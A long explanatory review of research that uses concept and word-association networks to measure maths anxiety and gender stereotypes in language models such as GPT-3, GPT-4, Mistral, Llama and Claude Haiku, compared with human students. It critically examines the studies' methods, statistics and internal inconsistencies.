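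The textual version takes each word's valence from a dictionary, which weakens it as a measure of attitude, because a writer who dreads equations and a writer who loves them get the same score for "equation". With language models, though, researchers could apply it to a chatbot's replies to pupils who ask for help with algebra, and those replies are much closer to ordinary use than a list of three words.

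### What GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered

Abramski and colleagues applied the behavioural version to language models in 2023. They used ten cues: math, physics, science, teacher, scientist, school, biology, art, chemistry and STEM. For each cue, they ran the prompt until they had at least 159 three-word answers, to match the number of students in the 2019 study. They didn't assign the models a role. In about 5% of cases a model repeated the cue, and they discarded those answers. They collected the GPT-4 answers a few days before the service became unavailable in Italy at the end of March 2023.

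The results for "math" were as follows. The last row gives the share of words, such as most technical terms, that an emotion dictionary links to no emotion.

| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Students (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of "math" (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Label of "math" | Negative | Negative | Neutral | Negative |
| Different words in the frame | 30 | 134 | 149 | 48 |
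| Positive words | 6% | 18% | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral words | 33% | 32% | 53% | 44% |
| Negative words | 61% | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| Words without emotional content | 37% | 56% | 74% | 84% |

These figures come from the May 2023 preprint. The June 2023 journal version has the same numbers throughout, but in it Abramski and colleagues call the second model "GPT-3.5" instead of "ChatGPT".

The paper's text is less reliable than its numbers. The abstract of the journal version reports that the models associated math with negative concepts "in 6 cases out of 10", but this is the figure for GPT-3 alone. The discussion section includes GPT-4 among the models with "strongly negative associations" for academic concepts such as math, although only a tenth of GPT-4's words for math were negative. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students*, a 2025 follow-up, repeats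 the claim, citing the study as evidence that all three models framed mathematics negatively. Smaller errors include the statement that ChatGPT gave "almost twice as many" different words for math as GPT-3, when the table lists 134 for ChatGPT and 30 for GPT-3.

The label for GPT-4's frame is also questionable. The paper calls the frame positive, but its own rule is to use the most frequent label, and 53% of the words were neutral. "Positive" is right only if the rule ignores neutral words and checks whether positive words outnumber negative ones. Stella and colleagues present both rules in the 2019 paper as if they were the same. The two rules give the same label for their students' view of mathematics, but different labels for GPT-4's frame.

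Some of the negative words were complaints, such as "boring", "tedious" and "frustrating" from GPT-3 and "stressful", "overwhelming" and "dreadful" from ChatGPT. The others were technical terms, such as "equation" and "formula", which the models had rated as negative. In ChatGPT's frame, 54% of the words without emotional content were negative. GPT-4 rated most technical terms as neutral or positive, but it still produced "anxiety", "intimidating" and "struggle" for math. It produced no such words for physics, where the negative answers included "chaos" and "nuclear".

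The older models' associations were not all negative. ChatGPT rated four of the ten cues positively, including physics, which the Italian students had disliked almost as much as mathematics. Its frame for "STEM" was also positive, with words like "innovation" and "progress". GPT-3 rated "school" and "teacher" low along with "math", and linked physics to "hard" and "difficult". Some negative words did not reflect an attitude to the subject. For example, GPT-3 linked chemistry to "poison" and "acrid", which accurately describe some chemicals. A high share of negative words can therefore mean different things for different subjects.

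### How much depends on the design

The students named their words first and rated them later. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) describes the same order for people, so it is still the usual one. Abramski and colleagues asked the models for the words and the ratings in a single prompt, which could have affected both. When a prompt also asks a model to rate how each word makes it feel, the model may produce words that are easy to rate, such as "boring" instead of "triangle". This would fit the table, where only 37% of GPT-3's words had no emotional content, compared with 84% of the students' words. But it can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4 reached 74% with the same prompt.

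The ratings have a similar problem, because a model may continue a pattern it has started. After "boring, 1" and "difficult, 2", a low number for "equation" continues the pattern, but the same model might give "equation" a 3 if asked about it separately. Abramski and colleagues did compare the words with valence and arousal ratings that people had given for a published dictionary. By those ratings, ChatGPT's words for math were a mixture of calm and anxious ones. Its words for "school" were mostly calm, although the model had rated some of them, such as "algebra", negatively. The researchers take this difference between the human and model ratings as evidence that the method captures a model's particular outlook. It could equally be an effect of the prompt, and asking for the ratings in a new conversation would help to tell the two apart.

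This objection does not apply to the mean ratings in the first row of the table, because the researchers asked for the rating of each cue separately and used the same fixed scale for every model. The rise from 2.0 to 3.3 between ChatGPT and GPT-4 is therefore better evidence of a change than the fall in negative words from 50% to 10%.

Those percentages depend on the choice of cues, because each word is labelled relative to the model's own pool of ratings. Adding ten pleasant cues, such as "holiday" and "music", could have changed the labels of some mathematics words from neutral to negative. The students' labels come from a different pool, because their cues included hundreds of words from Wikipedia. Abramski and colleagues write that they used the same ten cues as the 2019 study, but only six of them (math, physics, chemistry, biology, art and school) were among the ten that every student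 saw. The 46% for students and the 61% for GPT-3 are therefore not on the same scale.

The researchers chose a significance level of 0.1 to detect more departures from neutral in a small sample, but this adds some noise. A word that is really neutral still has about a 10% chance of being labeled positive or negative, and about a 5% chance of being labeled negative. If all 149 words in GPT-4's frame were neutral, around seven would be labeled negative by chance. The frame had about fifteen negative words, or 10%. Words like "frustrating" are clearly not there by chance, but the 10% share is too close to the noise to make much of. GPT-3's frame had about eighteen negative words out of 30, where chance would produce one or two.

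The threshold matters most for rare words. A word that a model gave only once has only one rating, and if one ignores ties, the Kruskal–Wallis statistic for a single rating can't exceed 3, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.083. Such a word can get a label at the 0.1 level if its rating is extreme, but normally not at 0.05. At 0.05, a good part of the rare words in the large ChatGPT and GPT-4 frames might have been labeled neutral.

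The percentages also give rare words too much weight, because they count each different word once, however often it came up. If a model answered "numbers" 300 times and "boring" and "dull" once each, two of its three different words would be negative. Its frame would then be 67% negative, even though a person who asked it about mathematics would almost never see the negative words. The published shares can't distinguish this model from one that calls mathematics boring in every answer. Weighting each word by its frequency would fix this.

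The student study sampled 159 people, and a larger sample would better show how Italian students in general see mathematics. The 159 language model samples all come from the same system, so drawing more would only give a more exact picture of how that model responds to that prompt at that setting. The uncertainty of ±0.1 around GPT-3's mean rating covers only this sampling variation. It doesn't cover how the ratings might change if the prompt used "maths" or "mathematics", or if it were in Italian, the language the researchers used with the students.

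Sampling a model 159 times can give much less varied answers than asking 159 people. GPT-3 produced at least 477 words for "math", but only 30 different ones, so each came up about sixteen times on average. Repetition depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, which was 0.7 for GPT-3. A higher temperature would enlarge a model's frame without adding knowledge, yet Abramski and colleagues treat the newer models' larger frames as a sign of richer knowledge. The comparison with the students is also doubtful. The 2019 study built one version of the students' network from all answers and another from only those that at least two people gave. The students' frame has 48 words, which is very few for 159 teenagers with three answers each. If that figure comes from the second version, the students' frame looks poorer than the models' frames mainly because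 it leaves out the unusual answers.

None of this casts doubt on the overall trend, in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT were clearly negative about mathematics when asked in this way and GPT-4 was much less so. To explain the improvement, Abramski and colleagues mention better training data and training on human feedback, in which people reward a model for answers they prefer. They also speculate that GPT-4 might be more aware of biases or, like students with little maths anxiety, have a stronger sense that mathematics is part of its identity. Feedback training is a much simpler explanation. It tends to make a model's answers more pleasant about most things, so the higher rating for math may not reflect a change specific to mathematics. Comparing the mean ratings for all ten cues would help to check this.

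### Can a model stand in for an anxious student?

The title of the 2023 study describes the models' answers as "mirroring" the maths anxiety of high-school students. Since nobody had measured those students' anxiety, the comparison showed only that two sets of words were about equally negative. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* did measure anxiety, in two groups of 70 and 57 psychology students. The students filled in a questionnaire about how anxious they feel when they are tested on mathematics, when they need it in daily life (to split a bill, for instance), and when they watch other people do it. They also did the association and rating tasks.

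This time the researchers built a separate network for each person. They labelled a word negative if its rating fell in roughly the lowest quarter of that person's own ratings, which allows for people who never use the bottom of the scale. From each network they took the valence of "math" and "anxiety" and each word's degree, or number of links. They then fitted linear regressions to test whether these features predicted the questionnaire scores.

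In students, three features predicted total anxiety and anxiety about being tested. Both were higher in students who rated "math" more negatively, rated "anxiety" more positively, and had more links to "anxiety". The association with positive ratings of "anxiety" is odd, and it suggests that an anxious mindset is not just a network with more negative words. Little of the prediction comes from the network, because two of the three features are ratings that need no links, and the number of links to "math" was not significantly correlated with any form of anxiety in either group. The samples are small for regressions with three or four predictors, and the researchers chose between the two versions by looking at the same data, so the strength of the relationship is probably somewhat overstated. They describe the study as exploratory.

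The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o play psychology students, 300 for each model, and gave them the same questionnaire and tasks. The regressions that worked for people didn't work for the simulated students. The researchers had argued in advance that such a failure would point to psychological mechanisms that people have and machines lack, since the instructions were the same for both. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that the simulated students didn't differ in any lasting way, as participants must for their results on two tasks to correlate. A real student brings the same dislike of mathematics to the questionnaire and to the word task. If simulated students differ mostly through random choices of words, a high anxiety score on the questionnaire won't go with negative associations in the word task. One could test this by giving each simulated student a stated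 level of anxiety and checking whether its network changes to match. A positive result would show that the model can play the part consistently, but not that it is anxious.

### The comparisons with GPT-oss

Two studies from February 2026 used a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run. Gariboldi and colleagues studied school and university subjects. Franchino, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026) studied exams and wellbeing in *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT*. Both report 994 participants. According to the first study, 606 were people (including the 159 students and 59 researchers from 2019) and 388 were simulations. The two studies share a public dataset, so their results don't confirm each other independently.

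The human participants' attitudes looked much like those found in 2019. Student groups framed "science" and "research" positively but mathematics and statistics more negatively, and the contrast was sharper among students with high maths anxiety. The anxious students' frames also contained fewer concrete words than expected by chance. Gariboldi and colleagues suggest that these students see mathematics as abstract and unrelated to real situations.

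To compare people with the model, both studies measured how much two frames overlap. If $A$ is the set of words linked to one concept and $B$ the set linked to another, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity of two frames is the number of words they share, divided by the number of different words across both. If "exam" has 40 linked words, "anxiety" has 50, and 15 of them are the same, the similarity is 15/75 = 0.2. Franchino and colleagues found that the frames of "exam" and "anxiety" overlapped three times as much in human students as in simulated ones. Gariboldi and colleagues also found more overlap between mathematics and anxiety in people than in the model. They conclude that the model reproduces the general cultural attitude to these subjects but misses the part that comes from experience, such as panicking in an exam.

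That is plausible, but many of the human students got different cue words from the simulated ones. All the simulated students got the same 40 cues, in which the only cue for a bad feeling was "anxiety" itself. Many of the human students got other sets, which also included cues such as "stress", "fear", "panic" and "failure". A person who sees the cue "stress" may well answer "exam" and "anxiety", which puts "stress" in both frames. The simulated students never saw that cue, so "stress" could enter both frames only if it came up as an answer. Some of the threefold difference could come from this alone, although Franchino and colleagues argue that any difference must lie in how people and models represent concepts, because they built all the networks in the same way. Some psychology students did see the same 40 cues as the model, and the data are public, so anyone could repeat the comparison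 with just those students.

The instructions could have had a similar effect. The prompt gave each simulated student a gender, an age, a year of study and a social background, and asked for original and creative answers. The human participants were told only to answer as fast as they could. Asking for originality discourages obvious answers, which may include "anxiety" as a response to "exam".

Both studies also split the simulated students into high-anxiety and low-anxiety halves at the median questionnaire score. The profiles didn't specify how anxious a student was. A median split always produces two groups, even if the scores differ only by chance, so differences between the simulated halves need much more evidence than differences between the human halves.

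### Newer models and larger samples

The largest dataset so far accompanies *Math Education Digital Shadows for facilitating learning with LLMs* (Esposito, Tricarico and colleagues, April 2026). It covers mathematical performance as well as anxiety and confidence. Esposito and colleagues generated 28,000 personas, some imitating people and others imitating AI assistants. They used 14 models from families that include Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek, Granite, Phi and Grok.

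This last feature addresses a weakness of the earlier follow-ups. When a model plays an 18-year-old facing an exam, a negative answer about mathematics may accurately reflect how such a student feels. The same answer from a model in its ordinary role as an assistant is more worrying, because that is how pupils use it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-oss all answered as students, so their results can't extend the series from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By testing the same model with both kinds of persona, researchers can check whether it gives negative answers about mathematics only when playing a character or also as an assistant.

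The 14 models also allow a comparison across companies, which the 2023 study did not, because its three models all came from OpenAI. But the 2023 study used models without a persona, and answers from an assistant persona are not quite the same. Continuing that series would require giving the original prompt to current models, preferably alongside a version that asks for the words and the ratings separately. The original version has ten cues with 159 answers each, so it takes 1,590 short prompts per model, plus the separate ratings of the cues.

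## Networks that measure gender stereotypes by spreading activation

A semantic frame contains only the words that link directly to a concept, so it often misses connections with gender. People asked for three words about physics may well answer "scientist", which may have a stronger link to "man" than to "woman", but hardly anyone would answer "man". Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, measure such indirect connections. They place a quantity called activation on a gender word, let it flow along the links of a very large association network, and compare how much reaches a target word from "man" and from "woman".

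### The same cues for people and models

The human answers come from the Small World of Words, the largest collection of English free associations, to which thousands of people contributed. The version the researchers used has 12,282 cues, each with 100 sets of three answers.

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*, gave the same cues to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, three small models that newer ones have since replaced. They repeated each cue 100 times, for a total of about 1.2 million prompts per model. The prompt asked for the first three words associated with the cue and gave one example, "water, beach, sun" for "sea". It didn't mention gender. After the researchers merged spelling variants and plurals, 11,545 cues remained in each dataset.

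As in a forma mentis network, cues link to their answers, but here each link also has a weight, the number of times the answer came up. The links have no direction, so if "cat" came up 20 times for "dog" and "dog" came up 25 times for "cat", the two words share one link with a weight of 25. The researchers removed every word missing from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and every link with a weight of 1, then kept the largest connected part of what was left. The resulting human network has 24,308 words and about 317,000 links.

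### How activation spreads

The calculation runs on software that Siew (2019) introduced in *spreadr*. At each step, every word keeps a fixed share of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights of the links:

$$a_{t+1}(j) = r\,a_t(j) + (1-r)\sum_i a_t(i)\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

Here $a_t(j)$ is the activation of word $j$ after $t$ steps, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between words $i$ and $j$, and $r$ is the share of its activation that a word keeps. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella set $r$ to 0.5.

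An invented network of five words shows how this works. Its links are man–scientist (weight 3), man–family (1), woman–scientist (1), woman–family (3) and scientist–physics (4). "Man" starts with 100 units of activation.

1. "Man" keeps 50 units and passes on 50. Three quarters of its link weight leads to "scientist", which receives 37.5 units, and "family" receives the other 12.5.
2. "Scientist" keeps half of its 37.5 units and passes on 18.75. Its links have a total weight of 8, and the link to "physics" has a weight of 4, so "physics" receives 9.375 units.

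If the 100 units start at "woman" instead, "scientist" receives 12.5 in the first step and "physics" receives 3.125 in the second. "Physics" therefore gets three times as much activation from "man" as from "woman", although it has no direct link to either.

The size of this gap depends on the number of steps. After six steps, "physics" has 17.6 units from "man" and 9.1 from "woman", so the ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.9. After very many steps both numbers approach 16.7, because activation in a connected network of this kind settles in proportion to each word's total link weight, wherever it started. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella stop after twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two words furthest apart. That gives six steps in the toy network, but the real networks for people and models can have different diameters and therefore different numbers of steps.

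Siew calls the choice of such settings "somewhat arbitrary" and wants researchers to check that their results hold across a range of values. The gender study used one value for the share of activation that a word keeps, whereas each of Siew's own simulations used at least four.

### From activation to a bias score

The study starts activation at ten gender words in five pairs: woman/man, female/male, girl/boy, mother/father and feminine/masculine. The targets are 50 adjectives from earlier research on gendered wording in job advertisements. Half are stereotypes of women, such as "gentle", "emotional" and "nagging", and half are stereotypes of men, such as "ambitious", "forceful" and "logical".

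Running the procedure from each gender word gives a table with a column for each gender word and a row for each word in the network. The researchers rescale first the columns and then the rows, so that a word doesn't score highly just because it has many links. For each target $t$ and each pair of a female word $p_F$ and a male word $p_M$, they then subtract one activation level (AL) from the other:

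$$\text{Diff}_F(t) = AL_{p_F}(t) - AL_{p_M}(t) \quad \text{for female-stereotyped adjectives}$$

$$\text{Diff}_M(t) = AL_{p_M}(t) - AL_{p_F}(t) \quad \text{for male-stereotyped adjectives}$$

A positive difference fits the stereotype in both cases. With 25 adjectives and five pairs, there are 125 differences for each kind of stereotype.

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test turns each set of differences into a single score. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and checks whether the positive ones have more of the high ranks than the negative ones. The usual effect size is the test's $z$ value divided by the square root of the number of differences. It is 0 if positive and negative differences balance, and it can't exceed about 0.87 with 125 differences.

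A network reaches that maximum whenever all 125 differences are positive, even if they are all tiny. The score therefore measures how consistently activation follows the stereotype, but is a poor measure of how strongly it does. The effect size for word vectors has a similar weakness.

### Results for people and three models

The 2025 study shows its gender effect sizes only in a bar chart, so the numbers below come from an earlier preprint of the dataset paper under the same title. In that preprint, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) used the same gender words, adjectives and settings. The published version of the dataset paper omits the gender results. All the values below are positive, meaning they fit the stereotype.

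| Adjectives | Humans | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female-stereotyped | 0.686 | 0.323 | 0.153 | 0.669 |
| Male-stereotyped | 0.695 | 0.200 | 0.722 | 0.412 |

All four networks contain gender stereotypes. Across both rows combined, the stereotypes are strongest in people and weakest in Mistral. The human scores for women and men are almost equal, while Mistral and Haiku have stronger stereotypes of women and Llama has much stronger stereotypes of men. Llama scores slightly higher than people on male-stereotyped adjectives.

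Llama's score of 0.153 for female-stereotyped adjectives is shaky. Its $z$ is about 1.7, which passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The test also treats the 125 differences as independent, but each adjective appears in five of them. If "nurturing" has an unusually strong link to "mother" and to words near it, that one adjective can raise several differences.

The gender words don't contribute equally either. Abramski and colleagues point out that "masculine" strongly activates many of the male-stereotyped adjectives in all four networks, while "father" activates many of them only weakly. This is unsurprising because "masculine" means having the qualities people traditionally associate with men. Someone who answers "masculine" with "strong" may just be explaining the word. Separate scores for the other four pairs would show how much of the effect depends on "feminine" and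 "masculine".

There are exceptions among the individual adjectives. Haiku, for example, links "courageous" much more strongly with "female" than with "male".

### Are people more stereotyped than the models?

Researchers can't answer this question with most tests, because a person's reaction times and a chatbot's word choices have no common scale. This method's main advantage is that people and models answered the same cues the same number of times, and the researchers processed all the answers with the same procedure.

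A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker stereotype, because the human and Haiku networks also differ in size and density. Repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from many people. Haiku gave about 15,000 different answers, while people gave about 117,000. Filtering out unusual words and links that occurred only once removed 73% of the human links but only 17% of Haiku's. Words have an average of 26 links in the final human network and 8 in Haiku's. Nobody has tested how much these differences in size and density affect the scores. A first test could be to thin the human network to the density of Haiku's and recalculate its score.

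Mistral's low scores could also be partly due to noise. Abramski and colleagues report that it often answered with "input", "output" or "association", apparently repeating words from the prompt. The WordNet filter keeps these because they are ordinary English words, and the links survive if Mistral gave the same answer to a cue at least twice. If "flower" and "monkey" both link to "input", activation can flow between these unrelated words. Enough such links would reduce the differences between "man" and "woman" and make the model look less stereotyped than it is.

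The comparison is also with a particular group of participants, mostly native English speakers from countries such as the United States and Britain.

### What the priming experiments validate

The argument for treating activation as a measure of association strength is based on semantic priming, people's tendency to recognise a word faster after a related one. In a lexical decision task, participants see a word, the prime, and then decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a real word. They recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "doctrine". If spreading activation models this process well, more activation should reach "nurse" from "doctor" than from "doctrine".

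Abramski and colleagues tested four networks with 50 target words, each paired with a related and an unrelated prime. In all four, the targets received more activation from the related primes, with effect sizes between 0.859 and 0.870. Across the 100 pairs, the correlation between activation and human reaction time was between −0.61 and −0.66, so people tended to respond faster when activation was higher.

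This was an easy test. For the target "reef", the related prime was "coral" and the unrelated one was "squash". For "broccoli", they were "cauliflower" and "metric". The paper lists the 50 targets almost exactly in order of how much the related prime sped people up, from 1.46 standard deviations down to 0.68, which suggests that the researchers picked targets with especially large priming effects. People were faster after the related prime for every target, and an effect size of 0.87 is the highest possible with 50 targets.

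The correlations are less impressive than they look. Half of the word pairs are related and half are not, so a measure could reach a correlation of about that size just by separating the two groups, even if it couldn't detect how strongly the words in a related pair are associated.

Siew had earlier drawn 100 targets at random from the same priming database and found correlations of only −0.25 to −0.27. Siew also used a different association network, one without link weights, so the choice of targets may not explain the whole difference. Still, the link between activation and reaction time is probably much weaker for ordinary word pairs than the validation suggests. The gender scores also depend on much finer distinctions than the one between "coral" and "squash", such as whether "forceful" is closer to "man" or to "woman".

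Psychologists have also long used priming to study stereotypes directly. *Sequential Stereotype Priming* (2018), a meta-analysis, describes it as one of the most frequently used implicit measures of stereotypes. The results depend on what participants do with the second word. In some experiments they classify it by the stereotype itself, for instance pressing one key for typically male things and another for typically female things. According to *Comparing person and people perception*, pooled results from such tasks showed a clear priming effect of about half a standard deviation. In tasks where the stereotype is irrelevant to the answer, such as lexical decision, the pooled effect was not significant.

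Tsamadi, Falbén and colleagues (2020), in *Stereotype-based priming without stereotype activation*, compared both kinds of task and also found an effect only when participants classified by stereotype. They traced this effect to a response bias, in which participants needed less evidence before giving an answer that fitted the stereotype. This bias can occur without the first word activating the second in memory.

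The network method's validation relies on lexical decision, yet lexical decision doesn't reliably show stereotypes in people, while the human network scores close to 0.7 out of a possible 0.87. Lexical decision may be too insensitive to pick up associations that exist. Or the network may mostly capture what people know about stereotypes, which they can report when asked for associations but which has little effect on how fast they recognise a word. The priming data support using activation to tell related words from unrelated ones, but they don't show that a difference in activation between "man" and "woman" measures an implicit bias, in people or in models.

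### From traits to school subjects

The 2025 results concern stereotypes about personality. They are at most indirect evidence of an association between gender and school subjects, because none of the 50 target adjectives names a subject. The closest are "analytical", "logical" and "intellectual", which many people would associate with mathematics. But a model could link "logical" with men and still link "physics" equally with men and women.

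Extending the method to subjects requires only new target lists for these three models, since their networks already contain thousands of other words. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, have since added such lists, including one of 18 arts words (such as "poetry", "dance" and "sculpture") and one of 18 science words (such as "math", "chemistry" and "calculus"). They tested people, Mistral and Llama on four topics: traits, professions, home against career, and arts against science.

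The human free associations showed the stereotype for all four topics, including the association of science with men and the arts with women. The models' results varied widely by topic. The paper gives effect sizes only in plots and doesn't separately discuss the models' free associations about arts and science, so it gives no clear figure for how strongly either model links science with men.

The study's main comparison was between networks built from free associations and networks built from definitions and from categories (a doctor is a kind of medical professional), which stood in for slow, deliberate thought. The human stereotypes were much weaker in the definition and category networks, which Abramski and colleagues take as a sign that structured knowledge helps people regulate bias. But the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, while the free associations came from volunteers.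 Lexicographers have little reason to mention gender when they define "engineering", so the contrast may reflect how dictionaries are written more than how people think.

The new networks also show why it helps to score male and female targets separately. In the human category network, both sets of targets were closer to the male words, which the researchers suspect is because "man" can also mean humankind. A single combined score could have hidden this general male default. In Llama's definitions, both female- and male-stereotyped professions were closer to the female words. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes professions as more male in general, and makes the reverse mistake about traits.

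The subject lists need some repair before use. The program that removes plurals turned "physics" into "physic", an old word for medicine. This is harmless in the free associations, where the word is only a label, but in WordNet "physic" means a laxative. Like the older word lists, the two subject lists also differ in concreteness, since one has "pottery" and "painting" and the other has "logic" and "calculus". That could raise the scores slightly, because Guilbeault and Desikan found a link between men and abstraction. Scores for individual subjects would be more useful than a single score for all of science, since a model may well treat biology differently from physics.

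Testing a current model takes more work because activation can travel through any word in the network. A researcher interested only in physics still has to collect associations for thousands of other cues. Repeating the full collection takes another 1.2 million short prompts for each model.

Better validation would require new data from people. Participants could see "man" or "woman" and then classify school subjects as quickly as possible. Researchers could then check whether the network's differences in activation predict which subjects people classify faster after one word than the other. Because such tasks partly measure response bias, the study should ideally include a lexical decision task with the same words. The results would show whether activation predicts anything about gender and physics in people, which the experiments with coral and broccoli can't show.

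## What can be read from a concept network, and what cannot

Concept networks have a clear advantage, despite doubts about their scores, because anyone can see the words behind a result. A reader can look up which words connect "man" with "logical", for example, whereas nobody can say what the 200th number in a word vector stands for. Abramski and colleagues, who developed the method based on spreading activation, also point out that it needs only answers. It therefore works on people and on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

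They write that such networks let policymakers, educators and developers identify a bias and the mechanisms through which it spreads. A network does show the mechanism behind the bias score, but it is much less clear that it shows the mechanism inside the model.

### The words behind a score

In the 2023 study of attitudes to school subjects, GPT-3 rated both chemistry and physics as neutral and linked both to many negative words. Abramski and colleagues noticed that chemistry's negative words were mostly about substances that chemists handle ("poison", "pungent", "acrid"), while those for physics were judgements on the subject itself ("hard", "difficult", "complicated"). The negative words for STEM were mostly about health problems that science might help to solve.

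A reader can use the words to correct the score. Leaving out words for what a field studies would make GPT-3 look less hostile to chemistry but would hardly change the result for physics. However, the method has no rule for deciding which words to leave out. "Complicated" could be a complaint or a fair description, and "hard" could even refer to hard materials. It would be safer to have several people sort the words without knowing which model or subject they came from.

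The network adds little to this example. Forma mentis networks have no links between the answers to a cue, so the words around "physics" are just a list.

A large association network offers more, because its scores depend on indirect links and a reader can trace them exactly. Because the shares of activation that each word keeps and passes on never change, the activation that reaches a target $j$ after $T$ steps is, before any rescaling,

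$$a_T(j) = a_0 \sum_{\text{routes}} \; \prod_{\text{steps}} \text{share}$$

where $a_0$ is the starting amount and the sum covers every route of $T$ steps from the gender word to the target, including routes that pause at a word. To find out how much a link matters, one can delete it and run the procedure again.

In the invented five-word network from the previous section, "physics" received 9.4 units from "man" and 3.1 from "woman" after two steps. Without the link between "man" and "scientist", "physics" receives nothing from "man" and 5 units from "woman". The amount from "woman" rises because the units at "scientist" are divided among fewer neighbours. Removing the link reverses the bias, so the link was responsible for the original bias toward "man".

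### Following a path

Abramski and colleagues drew the paths between words, which they call "mindset streams", in the human network and in Claude 3.5 Haiku's. They used the four pairs that combine "feminine" or "masculine" with "compassionate" or "forceful". In both networks, the paths from "feminine" to "forceful" were longer than those to "compassionate", and the reverse was true for "masculine". Using all four pairs was a good idea because, if "forceful" were simply a remote word with few links, it would be far from "masculine" too.

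The words on the paths between two concepts can show associations that bias scores don't. In the human network, many of the words on the paths between "feminine" and "forceful", and between "masculine" and "compassionate", had to do with sex. The paths that fitted the stereotype contained no such words, and neither did any of Haiku's paths.

Other readings of the paths are weaker. In the human network, the words between "feminine" and "forceful" were more often negative than positive, while those between "masculine" and "compassionate" were more often positive. Abramski and colleagues suggest that people may judge women who defy the stereotype more harshly than men who do. But "forceful" is a more negative word than "compassionate", and words tend to link to others of similar valence, as the 2019 study of Italian students found. The path from "masculine" to "forceful" would help test this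 explanation. If the words there are just as negative, the difference comes from the word "forceful" and not from how people judge women.

The paper also contradicts itself about Haiku. According to the results section, Haiku's paths had the same negative pattern as the human ones, but according to the discussion, only the human paths did. From the discussion's version, Abramski and colleagues conclude that human biases involve feelings while those of language models are "largely structural and probabilistic", a conclusion their results don't support.

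The four pairs are also a small selection from the 500 used for the scores, and all four start from "feminine" or "masculine", whose meanings already include some of the stereotyped traits. A drawn path shows only part of what produces a score, because activation spreads along every route. Several long routes with strong links can carry more activation than one short route with weak links. Deleting links therefore explains a score better than following paths.

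### Sparse networks and shared words

Haiku's paths between mismatched pairs were even longer than the human ones, and they contained less variety. Abramski and colleagues say that plainer paths are to be expected given the sizes of the networks, but they still take the paths as a sign of simpler conceptual knowledge. However, words in the human network have an average of 26 links and words in Haiku's have 8, and a path between two words usually takes more steps when there are fewer links.

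van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010), in *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, warned neuroscientists about this problem. In a network with $N$ nodes, $k$ links per node and completely random wiring, the average shortest path is roughly

$$L \approx \frac{\ln N}{\ln k}$$

This gives 3.1 links for the human network, which has 24,308 words, and 4.6 for Haiku's, which has 15,596. Density alone could therefore make a large difference, though these figures don't estimate the real path lengths, because associations are far from random. Comparisons within one network, such as "feminine" and "masculine" as starting points for "forceful", aren't affected by differences in density between networks.

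Van Wijk and colleagues tried several corrections and found none completely reliable. For instance, giving both networks the same number of links per node can throw away real links in the dense one or add accidental links to the sparse one.

Density may also matter for the 2026 follow-up, in which Abramski and colleagues compared networks of free associations, definitions and categories. These are the average numbers of links per word:

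| Source | Free associations | Definitions | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| Mistral | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3 | 28 | 23 | 8 |

Human stereotypes were weaker in the definition and category networks, which are also much sparser. Mistral's three networks have almost the same density, and its stereotypes of women differed little between them. Both patterns would be expected if sparse networks produced lower scores. Density can't explain everything, though, because the same network of Llama's definitions linked science with men but went against the stereotype on male professions. Abramski and colleagues call the models' stereotypes "random and unstable".

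Another problem is that each word has a single node for all its meanings. The gender study's targets include "kind", "warm" and "tender". Activation that reaches "tender" through "steak" counts towards the emotional sense as much as activation that comes through "loving". If "man" and "woman" send equal amounts through "steak", these cancel out when the researchers subtract one score from the other, but the amounts may differ.

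Abramski and colleagues mention "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. A network with one node for "black" can't show which meaning the model used. Some research depends on this distinction. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used these two words to study whether training that suppresses sensitive concepts makes a model less aware of race, and so more biased.

### A setting that changed the result

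Abramski and colleagues considered two ways of rescaling the activation from different starting words. The L1 norm divides each value by the sum of all the values, and the L2 norm divides it by the square root of the sum of their squares. They used L2 for most of the study.

The choice mattered when Abramski and colleagues measured emotions towards American political parties. They compared how much activation "democrat" and "republican" sent to nearly 1,000 words for each of eight emotions. With L2, all eight emotions in a given network were linked more strongly to the same party. People, for example, seemed to feel both more joy and more sadness towards Republicans. With L1, people linked Republicans with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, and Democrats with joy and trust. The researchers published the L1 version as the main result because it fitted Robert Plutchik's theory of emotions, in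 which joy and sadness are opposites.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Each row gives the final activation from one party word.

| Start | "vote" | "joy" | "anger" | "elephant" | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "democrat" | 80 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 81.3 |
| "republican" | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 58.3 |

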